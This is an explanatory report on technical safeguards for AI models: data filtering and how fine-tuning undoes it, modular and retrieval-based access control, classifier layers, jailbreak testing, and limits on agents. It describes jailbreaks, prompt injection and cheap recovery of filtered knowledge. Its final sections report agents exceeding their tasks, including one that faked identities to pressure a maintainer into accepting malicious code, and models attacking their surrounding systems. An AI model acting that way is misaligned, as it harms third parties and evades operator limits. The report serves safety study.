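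A filter can also fail on technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that the filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it.

Computer security is harder to separate from useful skills than virology is. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and much of the relevant text is about ordinary programming. In October 2026, Moonshot tried to separate hacking ability from useful skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class (a parameter is a weight). That makes it more than 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

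Moonshot removed data related to computer security from the pretraining text and from the practice tasks on which it later rewarded the model for success. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the released version scored 81 per cent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The released version failed twice as often, but it still succeeded at most of the tasks and did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says it does not want to publish weights that would raise the highest level of hacking ability available to anyone. A modest reduction might meet that standard if stronger models are already available. The scores don't measure how the model would perform after an attacker fine-tuned it on the missing material.

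### Models trained on biological sequences

Some specialised models learn from DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. They can predict, for example, whether a mutation will make a protein work better or worse, which is useful for designing both medicines and more dangerous viruses. Researchers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for a university to retrain. The training data for Evo 2, which learns from genomes, excludes all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

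In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on some of the withheld viruses. They first held back one species and trained the model on its close relatives. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the genome of the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. Holding back a whole genus, the next larger group, made the task much harder. For papillomaviruses, 1,000 steps closed only part of the gap, and for herpesviruses, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

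Evo 2 also became better at predicting the effects of mutations. Wei and colleagues compared its ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. After 2,000 steps, the score had risen from 0.034 to 0.164. This approached the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses, but ESM-2 is fairly poor at this task. In a separate experiment, the researchers did not change Evo 2's weights and instead fitted a simple formula to its activations, using a few hundred measurements from each data set. These predictions were about as good as those from a model trained without filtering, so Evo 2 had evidently learned much of what it needed from other organisms.

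Nobody outside the project had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so it was unclear how much the filter had achieved. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, based on the design of ESM-2, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Filtering made them worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size, as larger filtered models gained only about a third as much as unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but just as much for other proteins.

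Results varied widely between viruses, and most of the average drop in performance came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest filtered model predicted mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one, even though influenza is an obvious pandemic risk.

Fine-tuning on the withheld proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore. Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for published protein models of this size, especially because anyone can download most of the relevant sequences from public databases.

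### Proxy tests, larger models and harmless sources

None of these experiments measured whether filtering makes it harder to build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* built its keyword list from documents that belong to the same project as the test questions, so the filter precisely targeted what the test measures. A developer who wants to exclude dangerous virology in general has no comparable set of documents to work from, and has to decide about thousands of borderline papers. Multiple-choice questions also don't test the practical skill of planning and correcting laboratory work. The results are good evidence that filtering can keep a defined body of facts out of a model, but they give much less information about how far that would hinder a real attacker.

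The effect of model size is also uncertain. Filtering became more effective with scale in both Rathi and Radford's medical experiments and Maiwald and colleagues' work on proteins, because unfiltered models improved faster on the excluded subject than filtered ones did. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their pretraining, to recover the excluded knowledge, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The studies' designs may partly explain this disagreement, since Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data and Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

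Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip past the filter. The results from gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with this, but they could equally reflect poor filters or subjects that are hard to isolate. No published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at that scale is yet as detailed as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

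A very capable model might not need the excluded passages. Researchers originally worked out the dangerous parts of biology from general principles and experiments, and a model with a good knowledge of chemistry and cell biology might be able to retrace some of their steps. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can combine scattered information into a conclusion that no single document states. They leave open whether this happens with dangerous abilities in practice.

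Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its score for predicting viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. Harmless data can therefore restore a good part of the ability that filtering removes, at least for this fairly simple task. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove general biology data too, and the model would lose much of its usefulness for medicine.

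### The price of restoring the knowledge

The table compares how much fine-tuning researchers needed in the main experiments. One step in Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning covered eight times as many tokens as one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the table gives their results in hours of computing rather than steps.

| Model and safeguard | Researchers | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models with unlearning | Outside teams cited by Casper and colleagues | Dozens to several hundred steps | Suppressed knowledge returns |
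| Language model, 6.9 billion weights, document filter | O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Still behind the unfiltered model |
| Language model, 1 billion weights, document filter | Glarou and Jaggi | 0.10 million tokens | Predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered model |
| The same model with suppression during pretraining | Glarou and Jaggi | 2.09 million tokens | Predicts medical articles as well as the unfiltered model |
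| Evo 2, viruses withheld | Wei and colleagues | 50 steps | Predicts a missing species as well as harmless DNA |
| Protein model, 3 billion weights, viruses withheld | Maiwald and colleagues | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip | Matches the unfiltered model on viral proteins |

Even the most resistant model in the table is cheap to attack. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a 10,000-step run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, and conclude that someone could undo the filter's effect for less than $100. That figure is somewhat too low if the filtered models had not caught up with the unfiltered model by the end of the run. But a run ten times as long would cost only about $500, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

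They expect attackers to struggle mainly with finding suitable text. The WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, with help from experts, to assemble a good collection of truly dangerous material. Someone with enough expertise to do that may not need the model very much. This argument is fairly convincing for a lone amateur but less so for a well-funded group. It also depends on the documents being hard to find, so it hardly applies to proteins. And an attacker can sometimes skip the fine-tuning, because a filtered model can still use a dangerous document it is given.

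### Grading biological data by hazard

If data is the main obstacle for an attacker, it may make sense to control data as well as models. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up the proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026). A related paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. The higher the level, the more the data could contribute to a dangerous ability in an AI model, such as designing a virus variant that spreads more easily.

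The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, not simply on which virus it concerns. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, discussed this choice in an interview with Lawfare, along with precedents in laboratory biosafety and genetic privacy law. For the same virus, a genome sequence might be freely available while measurements of how each mutation affects its ability to infect human cells might require approval. This is more precise than a list of forbidden pathogens, but someone has to judge each data set, and the judgement may change as models improve.

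The experiments on biological models give the proposal some support. Maiwald and colleagues' models did not perform well on a viral family without data from it, and filtering out one family had little effect on the others, so controls could be fairly narrow. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that they should not be too narrow, since withholding a single species had almost no effect when data from its close relatives were available. The controls would do little about sequences that are already public, but they could make more difference to new measurements, which take time and laboratory work to produce.

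The restrictions would hinder legitimate research. In the essay *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a writer at the University of Virginia applies the proposed levels to the start of the pandemic. Laboratories were then measuring how mutations in the virus's spike protein affected its ability to attach to human cells and escape antibodies. Vaccine designers needed the results quickly, but the rules might have restricted much of this work. Approved laboratories could still have shared their results, but many researchers who joined the effort in early 2020 had never worked on coronaviruses, and each would have had to wait for approval.

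## Keeping sensitive knowledge outside the core model

Filtering gives every user the same model. The company behind the virology assistant may want to provide advanced virology knowledge to the vetted laboratory but withhold it from the public. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models. To offer four sensitive subjects in any combination, it would need sixteen. Training one core model and keeping the sensitive knowledge separate, to be attached only for some users, is cheaper. Researchers have built removable modules inside the neural network for this purpose. A company can also keep the knowledge in documents and give the model access to them only when the user has permission.

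### How GRAM works

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a training method that the technology company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM gives the model one module for each sensitive subject and confines most of what the model learns about the subject to that module.

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons for each subject to every layer of the network. In a model with 800 million weights, each module had about 49 million.
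2. When the model trains on general text, the algorithm updates the core. For a fifth of this text it also switches on one module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
3. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses the core and the virology module together to predict the next word. The algorithm always updates the module, but updates the core only about half the time.
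4. When someone uses the model, the operator switches on the modules that this user may have and leaves out the rest.

The developer still has to label the training text by subject, so GRAM needs much the same kind of classifier as filtering does.

Roland and colleagues measure the results with a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record how its loss falls. The ratio is the number of training steps the ordinary model took to reach the tested model's loss, divided by the number it took to reach its own final loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology papers means that the tested model predicts them as well as the ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and much lower for those it removes.

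The fraction in step 3 is a compromise. In a series of small models, the ratio on general text was 0.90 when sensitive text never updated the core and 0.97 when it always did. But the ratio on removed subjects also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, because more of the knowledge ended up in the core.

### Children's stories and scientific papers

The researchers started with two million short children's stories on 48 topics, all written by a language model. They made modules for four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, and trained a model with only 26 million weights. In one test story, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. In the model's continuation, he finds a small, glowing alien outside when the alien module is on, and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

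The table gives the average compute ratios for GRAM and three alternatives. Filtering required five models, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them. For LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the researchers trained a core on the other 44 topics, froze it, and fine-tuned a small set of add-on weights for each of the four. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's guesses about the unwanted subject as uncertain as possible.

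| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after an attacker's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratio is still 0.77 after the developer removes the topic because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English. The filtered models, which had never seen the topic, did no worse. Fine-tuning restored almost everything that MaxEnt had suppressed.

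For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. They included the general papers so that a model without its virology module would not do badly just because it had never seen the format of a scientific paper.

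GRAM and LoRA both came close to the filtered models on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, and took a fifth of the computing power to train. They also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models, whereas MaxEnt again failed to resist it. However, the fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the text in the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from filtered models.

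Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one training run yields 2⁴ = 16 configurations. During training the model never had more than one module on at a time, but with all four on it predicted virology papers just as well as it did with only the virology module on. LoRA's add-ons did not combine as well, and switching them all on made the model worse at every subject. Combining modules matters for a customer that needs both virology and computer security, such as a government laboratory.

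### Missing labels and larger models

No developer can label trillions of words perfectly, so Roland and colleagues tested the methods after removing the labels from half the training data for a model with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated all unlabelled text as general, so half of the virology papers went into the core. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and updated the whole network. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, at 0.96 against 0.99.

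The likely reason is an effect that researchers call absorption. Once the labelled papers have made the virology module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too, so deleting it removes what the model learned from both. It is less clear how well GRAM would work with a real classifier, which may miss the same kind of document every time, such as a technical passage in a history of medicine. Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future research.

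They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on virology when the module was off. Larger models also recovered less under attack, partly because the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every size while the training data grew. A large model without its virology module still predicts virology papers better than a small one. The two largest sizes had only one training run each, and Kimi K3 has 560 times as many weights as the largest.

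GRAM has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be", according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. The tests all measured how well a model predicts text, not whether it could help someone plan an experiment. The researchers did not fine-tune their models into assistants, so they do not know whether doing so would weaken the separation. As with filtering, some subjects may be too closely connected to separate.

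### Modules for one subject, one owner or one article

GRAM builds on an earlier method, SGTM (selective gradient masking). In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and set aside a small part of the network for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only that part, and the researchers set it to zero after training. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 50 steps. SGTM also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than filtering out all four subjects did, but training took 5 to 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance.

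Shilov and colleagues also tested missing labels, using children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish part of the network, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. SGTM has one removable part, so it gives a developer two versions of a model. Maiwald and colleagues see this as SGTM's advantage over filtering, since the developer can offer the full version to trusted users.

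In FlexOlmo, the modules belong to the owners of the data. A newspaper publisher, for example, can download a public model, train a module on its own archive while leaving the public part unchanged, and hand over only the module. A router in the finished model chooses which modules process each token. If the publisher later withdraws, the operator deletes the module without retraining anything. The removal is complete because no other part of the network has learned from the archive. With GRAM, by contrast, some knowledge of a sensitive subject also reaches the core.

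Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, simulated seven such owners. Adding their modules raised the public model's average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. To test whether an owner's data could be extracted from a module, the researchers prompted the model with the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. It reproduced 0.7 per cent of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen them. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend a training method that formally limits how much a module can reveal. An owner cannot remove a module from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

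Giving each source its own module becomes impractical with millions of sources. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) instead assigned each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000 in each layer. Switching off one article's combination removed most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved those that other articles also contained. This suits a request to delete a particular document, but a company that wants to withhold virology would first have to identify every relevant article.

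### Permissions, approved sources and blocked sites

With retrieval, the company can keep its virology papers in a database instead of in the weights. *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that this also keeps answers up to date and lets users trace them to a source.

An operator can attach permissions to each document. When a user asks a question, the system checks the account, searches only the documents that user may open, and passes the best matches to the model. Shi and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that must base its suggestions on the company code each engineer has the right to see. The check has to come before the model reads any documents, because if the model received all of them with instructions to keep some confidential, a user might find a prompt that makes it reveal them.

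The operator can also limit where the model searches. With a list of approved databases and websites, the model can open only those, so it misses any useful source that nobody has reviewed yet. A list of blocked sites leaves the rest of the internet open, including any site where someone has posted a copy of a blocked paper. Either list has to apply to every connection the system can make. Otherwise, an AI agent whose search tool refuses to open a page might write a short program to download it.

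### The open-book test

A model that lacks certain knowledge can still use it if someone supplies it in a document. *UnUnlearning* (2024) concludes that even if developers remove the knowledge perfectly, they will need to filter content while the model is in use.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it. The model being tested saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract in the open-book version.

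The filtered models did well on the open-book version, but models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did not, even though the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking apparently also disrupts how a model processes unwanted text in the prompt, so it can stop the model from using information supplied there, which filtering alone does not do.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on biology papers and repeated the open-book test. None of the safeguards they tried, alone or combined, held up, probably because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies the information that filtering had removed.

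Like filtering, other methods that remove knowledge probably fail when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this of SGTM, and nothing in GRAM's design would prevent it.

### Would the person need the model?

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is convincing for the questions in their test, which anyone could answer after reading one abstract. It is less convincing for a long project, in which someone has to find dozens of papers, understand the terminology, reconcile contradictory methods and work out why an experiment failed. A model could help with all of these tasks even if every paper is public.

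How much a model could help may depend on what it already knows. A model trained without virology might not know which terms to search for, or recognise that a paper leaves out an essential step. *AI for Biologists* notes that access to a tool does not teach an AI agent to use it well, which is why developers now supply agents with written instructions for particular tasks. But a capable model could learn the vocabulary from a review article and then search again.

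None of these studies tested which is closer to the truth. In the open-book test, the researchers gave the model the right abstract, so it never had to search. A better experiment would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search engine and harmless research tasks of similar difficulty, then compare how often each finds and correctly uses the papers it needs. Including a group of people working without a model would show how much either model adds. If the filtered model did much worse, filtering would still offer some protection when dangerous papers can be found by searching.

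### The virology assistant, hosted and published

As long as the company hosts the assistant, it can use either method. It could switch on a virology module only for requests from the vetted laboratory, or open a database of restricted papers only to the laboratory's account. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the database. It is then an advantage that a filtered model can use what it reads, because trusted researchers can still get expert help. Both methods depend on the company checking who its users are.

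A database is easier to control in detail than a GRAM module. The company can give a vaccine laboratory the papers on influenza and withhold those on smallpox, add a new paper the same day, and record what the laboratory's account opened. A GRAM module covers the whole subject it was trained on, and changing its contents requires more training. But with a module, the model has learned the subject as a whole, so it may find a connection that no single retrieved paper would suggest. The company could also use both, but it would have to leave out circuit breaking for the laboratory, or the model could not use the papers.

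The company could delete the virology module before publishing the assistant's weights, as Roland and colleagues propose. The public would get a model roughly equivalent to one trained on filtered data. The laboratory could still use the full version as a hosted service, but it would have to send its unpublished virus sequences to the company.

To avoid that, the company might send the laboratory the module to run on its own machines. Unlike filtering, this carries the risk that the module leaks. Anyone can download the core, so a single leaked copy of the module could let anyone restore the missing virology without any training. A module the size of those in the 800-million-weight experiment would take up only about 100 megabytes.

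The company also can't control what people let the published model read. Permissions and lists of blocked sites are part of the software around the model, and Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily disable such safeguards once they have the weights. Circuit breaking might stop a casual user from getting help with a paper pasted into the prompt, but not someone willing to fine-tune the model first. The remaining protection depends largely on who can get the documents. Any user who finds a paper in a public journal can give it to the model, but a paper held only in the company's restricted database stays out of reach unless someone with access shares it.

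## Restricting what a deployed system may say and do

While the company hosts the virology assistant, it can also limit what the assistant does with its knowledge. Providers usually put several safeguards in sequence because each misses some requests, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. Suppose someone with an ordinary public account asks which changes to a virus's surface proteins would help it escape human antibodies. The company can check this request at five points.

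### One request, five checks

The company first checks the account, which may show the user's name, employer, payment details and past requests, and whether staff have vetted the user for sensitive work. The company can use this information to decide how strict the other checks should be. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model Astra refuses a wider range of computer-security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk. But an account check reveals little about the request itself, and it fails when someone lies, uses a colleague's login or opens a new account after losing an old one.

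A safeguard classifier then examines the request. It is usually a small language model, like the classifiers that filter training data. It can recognise an explicit request for help with a weapon in many languages. But its only input is the wording of the request, so it cannot distinguish a vaccine designer from an attacker or tell how much detail the assistant will give.

Next, the assistant itself may decline a request. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on prohibited requests paired with refusals and similar harmless requests paired with useful answers, or rewards it for responding correctly to each. In adversarial training, developers collect attempts to get round the refusals and train the model to resist them. Because the model processes the whole conversation, it can use more context than a classifier that examines only the latest request. But it learns the rule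 from examples and may misapply it to an unfamiliar request. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to cover every situation a model will meet. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to obtain prohibited help with computer security, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent.

If the assistant answers, another classifier checks the text as it appears and can stop it partway through, which catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. The company can then show a refusal or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second option for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about computer security, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. A classifier that examines one conversation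 at a time may still miss a harmful project spread over several weeks.

Finally, staff and monitoring programs review stored conversations. They can detect that one account has asked about every stage of a dangerous process, or that several accounts are behaving in the same unusual way. The company can then close the accounts and improve its classifiers, but the user already has the answers.

How much protection several checks provide depends on whether they miss the same requests. If two classifiers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests and their errors are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss exactly the same requests, the second classifier adds nothing.

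### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Several companies added safeguards to their new models in 2025. As Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release could not rule out that these models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of such safeguards.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts instructions for purifying certain chemicals. The team built the classifiers in three steps:

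1. A language model wrote requests and answers for every category on the list.
2. Other programs translated and rephrased these examples, and added known techniques for getting round safeguards.
3. The team trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and included many ordinary harmless texts so that the classifiers would not block too much.

To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new examples.

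The classifiers' main purpose is to prevent universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked, and a universal one works for most questions on a subject. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because someone without training would need reliable help with many steps of a weapons project and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one.

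The researchers invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten prohibited questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But this prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a second version and tested it with automated attacks rather than human participants. The second version refused more than 95 per cent of the attacks, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It also refused 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary requests from Anthropic's users and took 23.7 per cent more computing power to run.

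In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the design. They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with a single one that judges each answer together with its request. To save computing power, they then had a small classifier screen all conversations and pass about 10 per cent of them to a larger one.

In the last stage, a probe took over the screening. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from the guarded model's own activations whether the conversation is harmful. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion weights, it would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. The probe passes some 5.5 per cent of conversations to a classifier, and the system combines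 their two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the system blocks the answer. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two classifiers.

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure means that a technique obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

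| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests blocked | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
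| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The newest design adds much less computing than the older one. If the older design added about as much as the one from 2025, the newest adds less than 1 per cent. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last row depends on a single failure. Even if the newest design were no more secure than the oldest, equally skilled testers would have found at most one failure about 12 per cent of the time.

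Nobody in the testing programme found a universal jailbreak for the newest design in about 1,736 hours. But experts outside the programme, using automated tools, found some for the previous design after considerable effort. The results of a reward programme can therefore make a system seem more resistant to the most skilled attackers than it is.

### How much effort experts need

Specialists at AISI try to defeat companies' safeguards and report the weaknesses they find to the companies. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested, but the work was becoming harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a public technique needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier model. The later model took more than 7 hours and required a new technique.

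Developers did not improve all their safeguards equally. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Davies, who leads AISI's testing team, puts the time needed to break them at about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to attack, since differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its safeguards matters more.

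In 2026, developers extended their strongest safeguards to computer security. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch) reports that AISI also found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious security request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents.

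Fable 5 resisted for longer. Anthropic says outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what an attacker would have to spend to defeat four leading models reliably. It found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to defeat, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Someone who only wants a harmful answer can choose the least protected model capable of giving it.

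These results measure how long experts take to find a technique, and a novice would probably need much longer. But once someone publishes a technique, others can use it within minutes, until the company blocks it.

A jailbreak may also give an attacker very little. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have defeated its safeguards, but Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges this but adds that every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

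Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in computer security, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in software that many companies used. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. As with other measures of marginal risk, the same dangerous answer will score lower as freely available models improve.

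### Limits on actions

An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything prohibited, for example by deleting a database or buying the wrong goods. Operators therefore limit its actions too:

- The operator chooses which tools the agent can use. An agent without an e-mail program cannot send e-mail, unless another tool gives it a way to do so.
- The operator sets permissions for each tool. An agent may be able to read a customer database but not write to it.
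- Spending limits cap the money, computing time or number of actions the agent can use before it has to stop.
- A sandbox separates the agent from the operator's other computers and may also restrict its internet access.
- For some actions, such as paying an invoice, the agent has to wait for a person's approval.

Refusal training works only if the model applies it correctly. Limits enforced by software outside the model can still hold when the model makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. But they can fail if the operator sets them up badly or the agent finds a flaw in the software.

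Suppose an electricity company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The agent gets a copy of the program in a sandbox, with a limit of two hours and $20. It finds the bug, writes a fix and runs the company's tests.

An agent without permission to publish can only propose the correction, which a programmer reads before deciding whether to add it to the live program. If the agent has misunderstood a discount for pensioners, the programmer can notice the mistake before it affects any bills. An agent with permission to publish can add the correction itself, and an automatic process may install it within minutes. This saves the programmer's time and lets the company correct dozens of faults overnight, but thousands of customers could receive wrong bills before anyone reads the change.

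An agent without permission to publish could still send customer records to a stranger if it can read those records and use the open internet. An attacker might cause this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. The company should therefore consider which permissions are dangerous together, and might give the agent real customer records or internet access, but not both.

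### What agents did with internet access

In July 2026, AISI ran a test in which agents had few such limits. It asked seven models to break into a simulated computer network, in 122 runs altogether. The agents worked in sandboxes, but AISI let them use the open internet to download tools, and it had switched off the developers' safeguard classifiers to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

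In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It had no permission to publish there, so it created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. It has since decided to restrict internet access more precisely and to monitor its tests as they run.

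Human approval worked in this case, but the person who provided this protection was outside AISI and had not agreed to be part of a test. AISI also notes that it had not told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone. Some of the tasks contained errors that made the intended solution look impossible. The incident is therefore good evidence that a capable agent may exceed its task when nothing prevents it, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

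Developers also train models to respect limits. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. In a similar test, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In September 2026, however, AISI found in simulations that Astra tampered with other people's software without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. Trained restraint evidently depends a good deal on the situation, so it is safer to enforce the most important limits outside the model as well.

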